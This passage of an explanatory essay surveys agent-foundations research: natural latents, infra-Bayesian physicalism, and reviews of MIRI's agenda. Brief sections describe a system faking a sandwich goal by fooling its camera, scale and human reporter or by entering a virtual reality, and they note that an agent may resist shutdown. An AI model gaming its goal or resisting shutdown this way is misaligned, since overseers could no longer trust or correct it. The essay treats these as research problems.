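Wentworth and Lorell call the condition on the left mediation. It means that for anyone who knows $\Lambda$, one piece carries no further information about the other. The condition on the right, redundancy, means that either piece alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$. $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Interesting latents usually meet these conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell allow small errors in both.

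They give the temperature of a gas in a closed container as an example. An observer can estimate the temperature very precisely from any reasonably large region of the gas. Once the observer knows it, the motion of the molecules in one region gives almost no information about the motion in a distant one.

A simple coin problem allows exact numbers. Suppose a bag contains equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Somebody draws a coin and tosses it in two batches, and $\Lambda$ is the kind of coin. Mediation holds exactly, because for someone who knows the kind, each toss is independent of the others. Redundancy improves quickly as the batches get longer:

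| Tosses in each batch | Uncertainty about the kind of coin after seeing one batch |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 bits |
| 3 | 0.14 bits |
| 5 | 0.04 bits |
| 10 | 0.003 bits |

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Bob's latent satisfies mediation and Alice's satisfies redundancy, then Bob's determines Alice's. When both conditions hold exactly, Alice's latent is a function of the first batch and also of the second, and the two functions always agree. For any fixed value of Bob's latent, the batches are independent, so the functions are independent too. Independent quantities that are always equal can't vary, so Alice's latent has only one possible value for each value of Bob's.

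If mediation fails by $\epsilon_{med}$ bits and redundancy by at most $\epsilon_{red}$ bits for each batch, then

$$H(\Lambda^A\mid\Lambda^B)\le\epsilon_{med}+2\epsilon_{red}$$

With ten tosses in each batch, Bob's latent leaves at most about 0.005 bits of uncertainty about the kind of coin. Bob might believe that coins have no bias and that a spirit writes down every toss in advance. As long as he makes the same predictions as Alice, he can almost always work out from what the spirit wrote which kind of coin Alice has in mind.

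In Wentworth and Lorell's numerical example, a coin's bias is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and Carol tosses the coin in two batches of 1,000. The latent to recover is the median of the first batch, meaning whether heads or tails came up more often. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median, mostly because of coins that are nearly fair. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

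They also prove that redundancy is necessary if Alice wants a guarantee against every possible Bob. Bob could use either batch itself as his latent, since someone who already knows that batch can learn nothing more about it from the other. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of each batch, which is what redundancy requires. So when both agents' latents satisfy mediation, Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent is natural.

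This exactly answers part of the agenda's question about which world-models allow ontology identification. If a goal refers to a natural latent, every model that makes the same predictions about the pieces and explains everything they have in common contains enough information to evaluate the goal. But the theorem doesn't show how to find the translation. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents, over which parts of the world.

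### When the conditions fail

Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if there is some fact that each piece reveals by itself and that accounts for everything the pieces have in common. Wentworth and Lorell expect the bias of a die to be an approximate natural latent between two batches of 500 rolls. That seems too optimistic for a die or coin that could have any bias, because nobody can recover the exact bias from a batch. Suppose Alice uses a rounded version for Carol's coin. These figures are approximate and don't come from *Natural Latents*:

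| Alice's latent | Uncertainty after seeing one batch | Shared information it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Which side the coin favors | 0.04 bits | 2.9 bits |
| The bias to within a tenth | 0.3 bits | 1.0 bits |
| The bias to within a hundredth | 2.3 bits | Almost none |

No rounding makes both errors small. A coarse rounding satisfies redundancy but not mediation, and a fine one satisfies mediation but not redundancy. Tossing the coin more often doesn't help, because longer batches also share finer details about the bias. This trade-off doesn't arise for the coins in the bag, because their biases are far apart.

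This matters less if Alice only wants her own concept translated. The theorem requires her latent to be redundant and Bob's to mediate between the batches, so hers doesn't have to explain everything the batches have in common. If Bob's latent is the coin's exact bias, it determines which side the coin favors to within about 0.08 bits.

A more serious limit for ontology identification is the assumption that both agents make the same predictions. Agents often change their ontology because the new one predicts better. In de Blanc's corridor and in the example of the missing gold, the old and new models disagree about what the agent will see, so the theorem doesn't apply to either case as a whole. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latents to find concepts that will survive a future theory, but only for parts of the world that the old theory already predicted correctly.

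The theorem supports Wentworth's broader conjecture, the natural abstraction hypothesis, that many different minds learning about the same world will form much the same high-level concepts. Wentworth and Lorell cite several pieces of evidence for it. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down most of what a word could mean. Researchers have found what look like human concepts inside neural networks, and can merge parts of different networks with some success.

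Wentworth and Lorell also suggest, as an intuition they don't prove, that a system with limited room to pass information along should tend to use natural latents. Any other latent that explains what the pieces have in common must contain at least as much information as a natural one. Their theorem guarantees that Bob's latent contains the information, but he may store it in a form that makes it very hard to extract. Christiano and colleagues had the same worry when they imagined a dictionary that grows with the size of the predictor.

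The vault example also shows how an average error can be misleading. Suppose the pieces are the footage from two cameras, and the owner's latent is whether the diamond is in the vault. The diamond is on display about half the time. On one day in a thousand, a robber has swapped it for a fake that fools both cameras. Either camera's footage then leaves only about 0.01 bits of uncertainty about the latent on average, so the theorem guarantees a translation with an error of at most about 0.02 bits. But all of that error can fall on the days when a fake is in the vault, which are the days the owner most needs to know about.

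Requiring perfect redundancy would not fix this. If the owner could always work out the diamond's location from the footage, a human simulator could do the same, and its answers would match the direct translator's. The theorem would then guarantee a translation only in cases where ELK is easy.

The pieces could be the left and right halves of the stone instead of footage, since the arrangement of atoms in either half shows whether the stone is a diamond. A glass fake would fail that test even if it fooled every camera. But the owner and the predictor would have to agree on which parts of the world those halves are, and an owner who could find them in the predictor's model would already have solved most of the problem.

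## Infra-Bayesian physicalism: a full formal theory and what it requires

Christiano, Wentworth and Lorell worked on ontology identification and set naturalized induction aside. Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at MIRI, and Alexander Appel addressed both problems with a single theory, which they published online in late 2021 as *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. They claim that it "realizes naturalized induction" and support the claim with exact definitions and proofs. The theory requires an agent's goals to be about computations instead of physical objects. In the original version, the agent also can't prefer that a computation not happen.

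### Hypotheses that leave things open

The theory builds on infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Appel had developed earlier for agents whose hypotheses can't include the whole truth. AXRP (2021) introduces it with two difficulties: the agent may be unable to consider the environment's exact form, or the environment may simulate the agent and treat it according to what it would do. An agent inside its world always faces the first difficulty, because it can't hold a full description of something larger than itself. Reflective AIXI gets around this with an oracle, whereas Kosoy and Appel let hypotheses be incomplete.

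Filan (2022), in *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, discussed with her an agent that has good hypotheses about the even-numbered bits of a sequence but none about the odd-numbered ones. A Bayesian agent has to assign probabilities to the odd bits anyway, and Kosoy pointed out that if these are wrong, it may never learn the truth about the even bits either. Here is an example with invented numbers:

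| | Chance that an even bit is 1 | Chance that an odd bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | 0.6 | 1/3 |
| Hypothesis A | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Hypothesis B | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Hypothesis A is exactly right about the even bits, but B fits the whole sequence better. After 2,000 pairs of bits, an agent that initially considered A and B equally likely will almost always favor B by more than a million to one. It will then be confidently wrong about the even bits, which it could have understood.

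An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. The agent assigns no probabilities to the members of the set, which is called Knightian uncertainty. For example, one hypothesis could contain every distribution in which even-numbered bits are 1 with probability 0.6, whatever the odd-numbered bits are. The agent judges each action by its expected result under the worst distribution in the set and takes the action whose worst case is best. Suppose a bet costs 50 cents and pays $1 if the next bit is 1. On an even-numbered bit, the agent expects to gain 10 cents under every distribution, so it accepts. On an odd-numbered bit, it expects to lose all 50 cents under the worst distribution, so it declines.

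The agent may turn down good bets this way, but if the real distribution is anywhere in the set, its expected result is at least as good as the worst case it calculated. Averaging over the set would lose this guarantee, because the average is just another Bayesian hypothesis.

### The towel on the camera

Kosoy and Appel first criticize the bridge rule. They answer the objection that Solomonoff's predictor would soon learn even a long rule by arguing that an agent that acts can need far more time. If it has to guess an $n$-bit password to get a reward, the time it needs grows in proportion to $2^n$, so twenty extra bits make the task take about a million times longer.

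They also think that bridge rules distort what an agent finds plausible. Suppose someone throws a towel over the agent's camera and every pixel goes black. A Cartesian agent has to take seriously the hypothesis that physics works normally until all the pixels are black, and then a constant of nature doubles. "All the pixels are black" is very short to describe in terms of the agent's observations, so the exception adds little to the hypothesis's length. In terms of physics, a camera under a towel is a very complicated arrangement of particles, and a law that mentions it would be absurd.

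A Cartesian agent also takes its own existence for granted, so it can't treat the fact that evolution explains its existence as evidence for evolution. Bridge rules also worsen a problem that Yudkowsky credits to Christiano, in which a distant superintelligence simulates the agent. The simulator can make the agent's observations easy to locate in the simulator's own world, so that the hypothesis that the agent is being simulated becomes the simpler one.

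### Programs, physics and the bridge transform

Kosoy and Appel's construction starts with a finite list of programs. $\Gamma$ is the set of all possible combinations of their outputs. With three programs that each output one bit, $\Gamma$ has eight elements. Only one is correct, but the agent may not have time to find out which. Some programs never finish, but each element of $\Gamma$ assigns them an output anyway. This is harmless because nobody will ever see those programs produce a different output.

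Each hypothesis also has its own set $\Phi$ of physical states, where a state is a complete history of the universe. One hypothesis might describe particles and another quantum fields. The hypothesis $\Theta$ is a set of joint beliefs about outputs and physics. Each belief assigns weights to pairs $(y,x)$, with $y$ in $\Gamma$ and $x$ in $\Phi$. The weights work like probabilities, except that they may add up to less than one.

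The joint beliefs matter because outputs and physics are connected. Someone who starts a program on a laptop may not know its output or what number will appear on the screen, but they know the two will match.

The bridge transform uses such connections to determine which programs the universe runs. Kosoy's informal test is to suppose first that a program outputs 0, then that it outputs 1, and compare the physical world in the two cases. If the worlds are completely different, the universe runs the program. If they are the same, nothing physical depends on the program, so there is no reason to think it is running.

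To express this formally, the bridge transform adds a set $\alpha$ to each pair. This set contains the elements of $\Gamma$ that the physical world leaves open. If they all agree about a program's output, the program is running. A weighting $\theta$ of triples $(y,\alpha,x)$, with $y$ always in $\alpha$, belongs to the bridge transform $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$ if

$$\mathrm{pr}_{\Gamma\times\Phi}\;\chi\,(s\times\mathrm{id})_*\,\theta\;\in\;\Theta\quad\text{for every function } s:\Gamma\to\Gamma$$

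Read from right to left, the formula first replaces each $y$ with $s(y)$, keeping $\alpha$ and $x$ unchanged. Then $\chi$ deletes every triple whose new $y$ is not in $\alpha$, and $\mathrm{pr}$ drops $\alpha$ from the rest. The result must be one of the joint beliefs in the original hypothesis. In other words, if we change the outputs in any way that is compatible with the physical world, the hypothesis must still permit the result.

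This example has a single program that outputs 0 or 1 and a lamp that is on or off. Each hypothesis in the table contains every weighting of the pairs listed.

| Hypothesis | Permitted pairs | Permitted sets $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp shows the output | (0, off), (1, on) | {0} when off, {1} when on |
| The lamp is off whatever the output | (0, off), (1, off) | {0}, {1} or {0, 1} |

The last column comes from testing triples such as (0, {0, 1}, off), in which the program isn't running. Changing the output to 1 gives the pair (1, off). The first hypothesis doesn't permit this pair, so the triple fails. Only sets with a single output remain, so under this hypothesis the universe definitely runs the program. The second hypothesis permits the pair, so the triple passes and the program may not be running. The sets {0} and {1} also pass, so it may be running too.

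The lamp can also depend only partly on the program's output. Suppose it is on 90% of the time if the output is 1 and 20% of the time if it is 0. The two distributions overlap by 20% for "on" and 10% for "off", so the lamp's behavior could be unrelated to the program up to 30% of the time. Kosoy and Appel prove that the probability that the program isn't running can be as high as this overlap but no higher, so here the universe runs the program with a probability of at least 70%.

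### Why one probability distribution is not enough

Kosoy says that with ordinary Bayesian hypotheses, the bridge transform counts more or less every program as always running. For example, suppose a Bayesian agent knows that the second lamp is always off and gives each output a probability of one half. If the program isn't running, the weighting should put one half on (0, {0, 1}, off) and one half on (1, {0, 1}, off). Changing every 0 to 1 then puts all the weight on the pair (1, off). But the agent's only distribution gives this pair one half, so the weighting fails. The only weightings with a total of one that pass are those in which $\alpha$ is {0} or {1}, so the program counts as running even though the lamp has nothing to do with the program.

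The agent must have Knightian uncertainty about a program's output before it can sensibly ask whether the universe runs the program. If it already knows the output, the answer is always yes. Kosoy's example is that the universe is always running 2 + 2.

An agent also needs Knightian uncertainty about its own choices. Suppose it is 90% sure that it will take action 1, and every outcome has a loss of 1. To evaluate action 0, it keeps only the part of its beliefs in which it takes that action, with a weight of 0.1. The expected loss is then 0.1 for action 0 and 0.9 for action 1, so the agent prefers action 0 only because it thought that action was unlikely. If the agent instead allows every probability for its own action, its set of distributions includes one in which it takes action 0 for certain, and both actions get an expected loss of 1.

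### How the agent finds itself

An agent's source code is also a program that takes everything the agent has seen and done so far as input and outputs the next action. The agent can obtain its own source code through quining, a standard programming trick.

Kosoy explained to Filan how this replaces bridge rules, so that nobody has to describe the agent's camera. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent considers two cases in which its own code receives a red room as input, one where the code outputs "lift the left hand" and one where it outputs "lift the right hand". If the physical universe differs between the two cases, the universe runs the code on that input, so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room.

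The number of copies doesn't matter, because either the universe runs the code on an input or it doesn't. Kosoy defends this by pointing out that two servers running the same program in different rooms seem to be two copies, but it is less clear how many copies there are if a single machine calculates every byte twice to guard against errors, or has thicker wires.

To choose a policy, the agent considers each one in turn and supposes that its code follows it. With $L(y,\alpha)$ for the loss, which depends on what programs output and which ones run, the loss of a policy $\pi$ is

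$$\mathrm{loss}(\pi)=\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[L(y,\alpha)\big]$$

where $\theta$ ranges over the weightings in the bridge transform that are consistent with $\pi$. The agent picks the policy with the smallest loss. (If it has several hypotheses, it applies the bridge transform to each and then averages the results with its prior.)

Kosoy and Appel add a restriction on what counts as consistent. Somebody could run the agent's code with false memories. If the agent took responsibility for what its code does in that case, it could never trust its memory enough to learn. So a policy applies only where the universe has also run the code on every earlier stage of the remembered history and the agent's computer has given correct results. They regard this definition as tentative.

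They also score agents, as Legg and Hutter did. Let $\xi$ be a distribution over policies that serves as a baseline. The score of an agent with source code $G$ is

$$g(G)=-\log_2\Pr_{\pi\sim\xi}\big[\mathrm{loss}(\pi)\le\mathrm{loss}(G)\big]$$

If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as the agent, the agent scores 10. Kosoy and Appel saw no obvious way to define a physicalist AIXI with the best possible score, but they expected to prove that agents can reach arbitrarily high scores. To check the theory, they proved that their calculation gives the same losses as the ordinary one when a boundary really separates the agent from its environment and nothing in the environment simulates the agent.

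Infra-Bayesian physicalism answers much of what Soares asked in 2015. The bridge transform tests whether a world runs an algorithm, a test he had found difficult to formalize. An agent doesn't need to exclude worlds that don't contain it, because its choices make no difference there. The loss can depend on things the agent never sees, so the agent doesn't automatically gain by covering its camera.

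The prior is less complete. Kosoy and Appel want a simplicity prior but didn't define one, although Kosoy told Filan that it wouldn't be hard to build something like Solomonoff's. Filan asked her how much work it takes to specify which physical situations count as which programs, and she replied that the prior allows any connection and the agent narrows them down with evidence. So in one hypothesis the atoms of Bensinger's apricot depend on the output of every program, and only the prior can make that hypothesis implausible. Under a simple hypothesis about particles, the agent also has to work out that the behavior of particular transistors depends on its code. This no longer adds to the length of the hypothesis, but it could take an enormous amount of computation, and Kosoy and Appel had not worked out how much the bridge transform requires.

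### Running more programs is never worse

In the second lamp example, the agent couldn't rule out that the program was running. This is true in general for the 2021 bridge transform. Kosoy's reason is that any description of the universe may leave out detail. Physicists might find something smaller than quantum fields, and it might be running programs that nobody knew about. Because the agent judges by the worst case, if it wanted a program not to run, it would assume that the program was running no matter what the agent did.

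Kosoy and Appel therefore require the loss to obey what they call the monotonicity principle: if more programs run, the loss can't go up. Kosoy gave a reader an example of an agent that cares about only two possible experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. Ignoring some complications, either, both or neither of them may occur, and the principle requires

$$L(\text{neither})\ge L(\text{red})\ge L(\text{both}),\qquad L(\text{neither})\ge L(\text{green})\ge L(\text{both})$$

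An agent can't hate the green room so much that it would rather have no experience at all. If designers give it such a loss anyway, Kosoy and Appel prove that the agent behaves as if it had a different one, in which each situation is as bad as the worst situation where at least the same programs run. Suppose the green room is torture:

| What the agent experiences | Intended loss | Loss the agent acts on |
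|---|---|---|
| Neither room | 5 | 8 |
| Red only | 2 | 6 |
| Green only | 8 | 8 |
| Both | 6 | 6 |

The agent was supposed to prefer nothing to torture, and the red room alone to both rooms. Now it is indifferent in each case.

For a selfish agent, death is therefore the worst possible outcome, and an extra copy of itself can never be bad. For an agent that cares about the world, the destruction of everything is the worst outcome, and creating another world can never do harm, however miserable its inhabitants are. Kosoy and Appel note that the principle also makes it harder to get a selfish agent to accept being shut down.

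A reader asked how such a theory could describe humans, who can easily imagine outcomes worse than death. Kosoy answered, "The short answer is, I don't know." She and Appel had suggested four possibilities. Humans may not be perfect physicalists, since evolution gave them no reason to be. The theory may be wrong. People may never be completely sure that death is the end, so what looks like a preference for death might be a hopeful belief about what follows it. Or perhaps we should accept the principle, though it is odd. They added that an AI system that adopted a person's values in this form would probably still choose well in most situations, because it would go wrong mainly when the alternative to destroying everything was even worse. This is not very reassuring, because people would badly want the system to choose correctly then.

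*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a 2025 revision, removes the principle, so an agent can now want a program not to run. Its author credits Kosoy with all the mathematics. The revision replaces the bridge transform with a "conservative" one, which starts from the cases where the physical world leaves as much open as the hypothesis allows. In Kosoy's summary, a program doesn't run unless the hypothesis contains a reason why it must. For the lamp that is always off, the only set left is {0, 1}, so the program isn't running.

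The revision gives up the principle that learning more should only narrow the possibilities, which Kosoy and Appel had considered important. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* includes a counterexample with two possible outputs and a single physical state. An agent that knows nothing about the output concludes that the program definitely isn't running. If it then learns that the output is 1, it concludes that the program definitely is running. The first conclusion was too confident, because the agent treated its ignorance of any connection between the program and physics as proof that there was none. The original bridge transform leaves both possibilities open in this case. Kosoy thinks the monotonicity principle still reflects a limit on learning, because an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that one isn't.

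### One ontology for every goal

De Blanc's agent lost its goal when it changed its model, because the goal was about the states of the old model. Each of Kosoy and Appel's hypotheses has its own physical states, so a loss that depended on those states would have the same problem. Kosoy and Appel considered requiring every hypothesis to include a map from its states to the states the goal is about, but rejected this because the map would be another bridge rule. If the goal were about paperclips, for instance, a short addition to a hypothesis would be enough to make a constant of nature double when all the paperclips are red.

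Infra-Bayesian physicalism makes the loss depend on computations. Every hypothesis has the same list of programs, so the loss is defined whatever physics turns out to be. When a reader asked what the physical states contribute to ontology identification, Kosoy replied that they aren't supposed to solve it. She wrote that the theory solves it "by asserting that" programs' outputs and facts about which programs run are "the correct ontology". Goals stated in other terms then have to be translated into this ontology.

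Kosoy and Appel show how the translation would work for an agent that wants gliders in the Game of Life. A program calculates how the grid changes, and a history of the grid counts as real if the universe runs the calculations that produce it. Similarly, for diamond, they suggest that the designer pick a theory of physics in which diamond has a definition and write a program that simulates that physics. Wherever the universe runs that simulation, the agent counts the diamonds in it. Different theories of physics may give definitions that agree in our universe but not in others, and Kosoy and Appel say that choosing one is a matter of definition.

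This removes one part of the problem, because an agent that discovers nuclei keeps its old loss. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* points out another benefit, that one can say exactly what it means for two agents with different sensors and motors to have the same goal.

But the problem of finding what a goal refers to returns in a new form. Yudkowsky's programmers knew about atoms but not about nuclei. If they wrote a simulation of classical atoms, a quantum universe would not run it exactly, because real atoms don't behave like classical ones. The agent might then find no diamond, much as AIXI-atomic found none. Kosoy and Appel would let the simulated theory be incomplete and use Knightian uncertainty for whatever it doesn't determine. This could work if the programmers' theory is vague in the right places, but a theory can also be wrong. One reader asked for evidence that incomplete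 models would turn rough theories of physics into usable losses, and Kosoy and Appel had left open even how to handle theories that involve chance.

The chosen ontology also commits the agent to a view that many people would not share. Kosoy told Filan that an agent of this kind accepts "no difference between a thing and a simulation of the thing". When Filan asked about two universes, a quantum one that simulates a classical world and a classical one that simulates a quantum world, Kosoy agreed that the agent's loss can't really distinguish between them. An agent that is supposed to make diamonds could therefore fill its computers with simulated ones. Kosoy said that people could find this view objectionable, or liberating because it does away with puzzles about whether we live in a simulation. The view is coherent, and it may even be right for minds, since many people would care about a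 simulated person who was suffering, but for diamonds it changes the goal. Kosoy and Appel have shown how to state goals that still apply when the physics changes, but they stipulated what those goals are about.

### Readers and later work

Few people have been able to check any of this. One reader interested in naturalized induction said they were "immediately hit with a giant wall of math" and were too confused to comment on the theory. Another kept losing track of the notation soon after each symbol was defined and asked Kosoy to explain the monotonicity principle without symbols, which she did. A third asked for an explanation suited to a five-year-old. Filan told Kosoy in 2022 that many people seemed to be putting off reading the posts because they looked mathematical and the benefit was unclear. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* is much easier to follow and can be read without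 the 2021 version.

Kosoy told Filan that if infra-Bayesian physicalism was a good account of naturalized induction, it ought to clear up the confusion about quantum mechanics. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* attempts this in a toy model. The Born rule, the standard formula of quantum mechanics, gives the probabilities for each measurable quantity, and the agent has Knightian uncertainty about how the quantities are correlated. The bridge transform then determines which copies of the agent exist, each having observed something different. Kosoy has also worked on extending the theory to infinitely many programs. She now calls it Formal Computational Realism, partly because it treats physics as meaningless without beliefs about computation.

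Most of the later results concern infra-Bayesianism in general and don't involve the bridge transform. In a review of the 2021 theory, Kosoy wrote that she had spent most of the past year on regret bounds and had made little progress on physicalism, though she had found no new problems with it. Regret is how much worse an agent does than the best policy would have, and a bound on it proves that the agent learns. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) gives bounds for an agent that repeatedly chooses among options when its hypotheses are sets of distributions. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), which MIRI and the British government's research agency ARIA helped fund, includes models that predict what follows one recommended action in each state and leave everything else open. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) examines how much computation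 such agents need.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe what they call the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. It handles simple decisions with finitely many outcomes and stores each set of beliefs as a short list of its corner points. They report that it had less regret in the worst case than standard learning agents. They also tested it on Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a second box, containing a thousand dollars, untouched. The agent did well, taking only the closed box. These results are encouraging signs that the underlying decision rule can run on a computer, but Aryal and colleagues didn't implement the part of the theory that deals with naturalized induction.

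Nobody has yet proved a regret bound for a physicalist agent. Kosoy told Filan in 2022 that one should be able to prove simple ones, for example if the agent can run an experiment that reveals which universe it is in and loses nothing by doing so. In 2025 *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* still called the missing connection to learning theory the biggest hole. So the theory defines what an agent should do given its prior, but nobody has proved that an agent following it would learn about its world.

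Kosoy has since proposed a definition of learning for these agents. She thinks an agent can't in general learn about the physical universe by experimenting, because one experiment might do irreversible damage. In her proposal, the agent first learns about mathematics by running programs on a simulator, and then writes the program that will interact with the world. To allow unlimited experiments in the first stage, the definition ignores any side effects of running them. Soares's Heating Up game depends on a side effect of that kind, because the heat from thinking destroys the prizes.

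## What the authors, reviewers and critics said of the method

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that had made AI risk one of its focus areas, organized a review of MIRI's research in 2016, five years before Kosoy and Appel published their theory. It had found MIRI hard to assess because few outsiders had the background to judge its work. After the review, it concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on the agenda, and tentatively that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks compared with other research it might fund.

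### Open Philanthropy's review

MIRI picked five results from the previous 18 months. Four concerned logical uncertainty, and the fifth concerned software that reasons about computations like its own. None dealt directly with naturalized induction or ontology identification, so the review is better evidence about the method than about these two problems. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) reproduces an email in which he also listed the paper on the grain of truth problem, which comes closer to naturalized induction. He gave that paper at least a 40% chance of a good rating from outside reviewers, a higher chance than he gave any of the papers they went on to review.

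Open Philanthropy's four technical advisors were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them read each of the four written papers, and seven computer science professors and a graduate student gave outside opinions. MIRI hadn't yet written up the fifth result, logical induction, so it presented that result in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, a program officer who spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

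The reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". They made an exception for a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on theorem-proving software, and disagreed widely about an unfinished draft by Kosoy. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Its advisors generally didn't think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing risk. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

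Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but recommended $500,000 instead. It gave that much partly because it was unsure of its own assessment, and partly because it credited MIRI with explaining early on why giving AI the right values would be hard.

The reception didn't surprise MIRI. Soares had predicted a 20% chance that an outside reviewer would call one of the papers on logical uncertainty good, 20% bad and 60% "meh". He expected most reviewers to accept the mathematics without quite seeing what problem it solved. His prediction shows that MIRI knew its papers failed to convey why it had chosen these problems, though it doesn't show that the reviewers were wrong.

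One outside reviewer wrote that MIRI's researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". Soares replied that they deliberately chose questions that didn't fit established fields, because some deep problems might be easy once somebody tried unusual tools, and he gave reflective oracles as an example. Another reviewer objected that MIRI proved what happens in the long run, while a designer needs to know whether a particular system behaves reasonably now. That reviewer preferred work like double Q-learning, which corrects a popular learning algorithm's overestimates of how good its situation is. Soares agreed that such work was valuable, but he expected machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI's help.

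A third objection was that real systems will rely on rules of thumb rather than proofs. Soares answered that a rule of thumb probably won't work if it approximates something that wouldn't work. This is a good reason to check the ideal before relying on an approximation of it. But his answer assumes that the rule of thumb approximates some ideal, which the critic of the chess analogy had doubted in 2014.

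Soares admitted that MIRI's choice of problems rested on mathematical intuitions that were very hard to convey. He hoped outsiders could judge those intuitions more easily as MIRI built a record of solving its problems or failing to. Logical induction soon provided some of that record. Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million over three years in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017), largely because an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of the result. Most of the advice it received still left it skeptical, but it now thought MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

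### Dewey's assessment and Soares's replies

In 2017 Dewey published his own view of what MIRI called highly reliable agent design, which covers the agenda's four topics on reliability. He understood it as an attempt to give complete, principled descriptions of reasoning and decision-making, and one of his examples was a theory of induction for agents in the physical world.

Dewey had trouble getting a clear argument for this research from his conversations with MIRI, so he wrote down the best one he could. According to that argument, advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people may be unable to intervene once it is capable enough. Designers who have no satisfying account of how a system should reason will make many mistakes, and even minor ones could be catastrophic, so they should begin with such an account. Dewey compared this work to basic science, which has often led to discoveries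 nobody could have predicted.

He still gave only about a 20% chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help people build aligned systems, assuming researchers did little other work on alignment. His estimate fell to about 10% when he accounted for other alignment work.

Dewey's main doubt was whether the theory would apply to real systems. He couldn't find a case in which a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone design or fix it. AIXI and Solomonoff induction came closest to what MIRI wanted, but engineers didn't seem to have applied either one. Two accomplished researchers had told him, however, that AIXI inspired their work. He granted that the lack of examples might just be because too few people had tried.

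Dewey also noted that few AI researchers supported the work. MIRI's unusual style and its position outside universities could explain some of this, but researchers had taken up other topics MIRI proposed, such as designing agents that accept correction. He acknowledged a counterexample in MIRI's decision theory, which he believed was a significant advance in philosophy but which had also won over fewer professionals than he would have expected.

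Finally, Dewey saw a more promising alternative, based on Christiano's writing, in which designers train a system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Such a system would need only a rough account of human values to avoid killing its user and to ask before doing anything drastic. He conceded that this might become much harder for systems far more capable than people, and that few researchers had studied the question.

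Soares replied that small choices made early can be very hard to undo. In the early 1970s, the designers of the C programming language marked the end of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and this choice still causes security flaws. The example supports being careful about foundations, but it doesn't show that programmers needed a new theory, because they already knew how to store the length.

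Dewey asked which failures the research would prevent. Soares answered that open problems usually didn't match failures in any simple way, and that he expected a better general understanding to help with many failures at once. He thought AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field already used, and he offered Shannon, Turing and Bayes as better examples of useful theory. His position is coherent, but it makes partial progress hard for an outsider to recognize, because nobody can point to a failure that a half-finished theory of naturalized induction has already made less likely.

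### What the machine learning agenda kept

By then MIRI had a second agenda, based on the premise that future general AI might have much in common with current machine learning systems (MIRI, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, 2017). *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) lists eight research topics for such systems. Naturalized induction isn't among them, but part of ontology identification is, under the name "generalizable environmental goals". This is the problem of making a system pursue a goal about the world, such as putting a sandwich in a room, when its training data come from sensors.

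In 2011 Dewey outlined an agent that learns a utility function over states of the world. Taylor and colleagues call this and a similar proposal by Bill Hibbard good general frameworks. But somebody still has to specify which utility functions are plausible, how observations bear on them, and what a state of the world is, which is where the difficulty with diamond began.

Their own suggestion does not require defining a sandwich. A person puts a sandwich in the room, and the designers record the state $G$ of the system's model at that moment. A function $\phi$ then reduces every state of the model to a short list of numbers, and the system gets a higher utility the closer its current list is to the list for $G$.

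The method depends on the choice of $\phi$, because the system might fake a sandwich by putting a printed picture in front of the camera, placing a rock of the right weight on the scale, and tricking the person who reports what is in the room. Taylor and colleagues suggest choosing a $\phi$ whose values help predict future observations. Moving the camera would reveal that the picture was only paper, so the fake would probably get different values from a real sandwich.

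This doesn't work if the system plugs its sensors into a virtual reality that shows a perfect sandwich forever, because no future observation would reveal the difference. Taylor and colleagues therefore propose that $\phi$ should also change slowly. Just before the system enters the virtual reality, it could still turn back and see an empty table, so the values of $\phi$ should be far from those for $G$. If they can't change abruptly, they will still be far from those for $G$ just after it enters.

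But a limit on speed alone doesn't keep the list away from $G$'s. If the list is 10 units away when the system enters the virtual reality and can move at most 1 unit per step, it could match $G$'s exactly after ten steps. Taylor and colleagues present the idea as plausible and say it needs more theoretical and experimental work.

The sandwich is a much smaller problem than Yudkowsky's diamond, because nobody has to score every possible universe and a person can check whether there is a sandwich on the table. However, the recipe assumes a model with a fixed kind of state. If the system replaces its model, the designers have to find $G$ again, perhaps by putting out another sandwich. They then face the same question de Blanc and Soares asked about a change of ontology.

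### One confusion about agents inside their world

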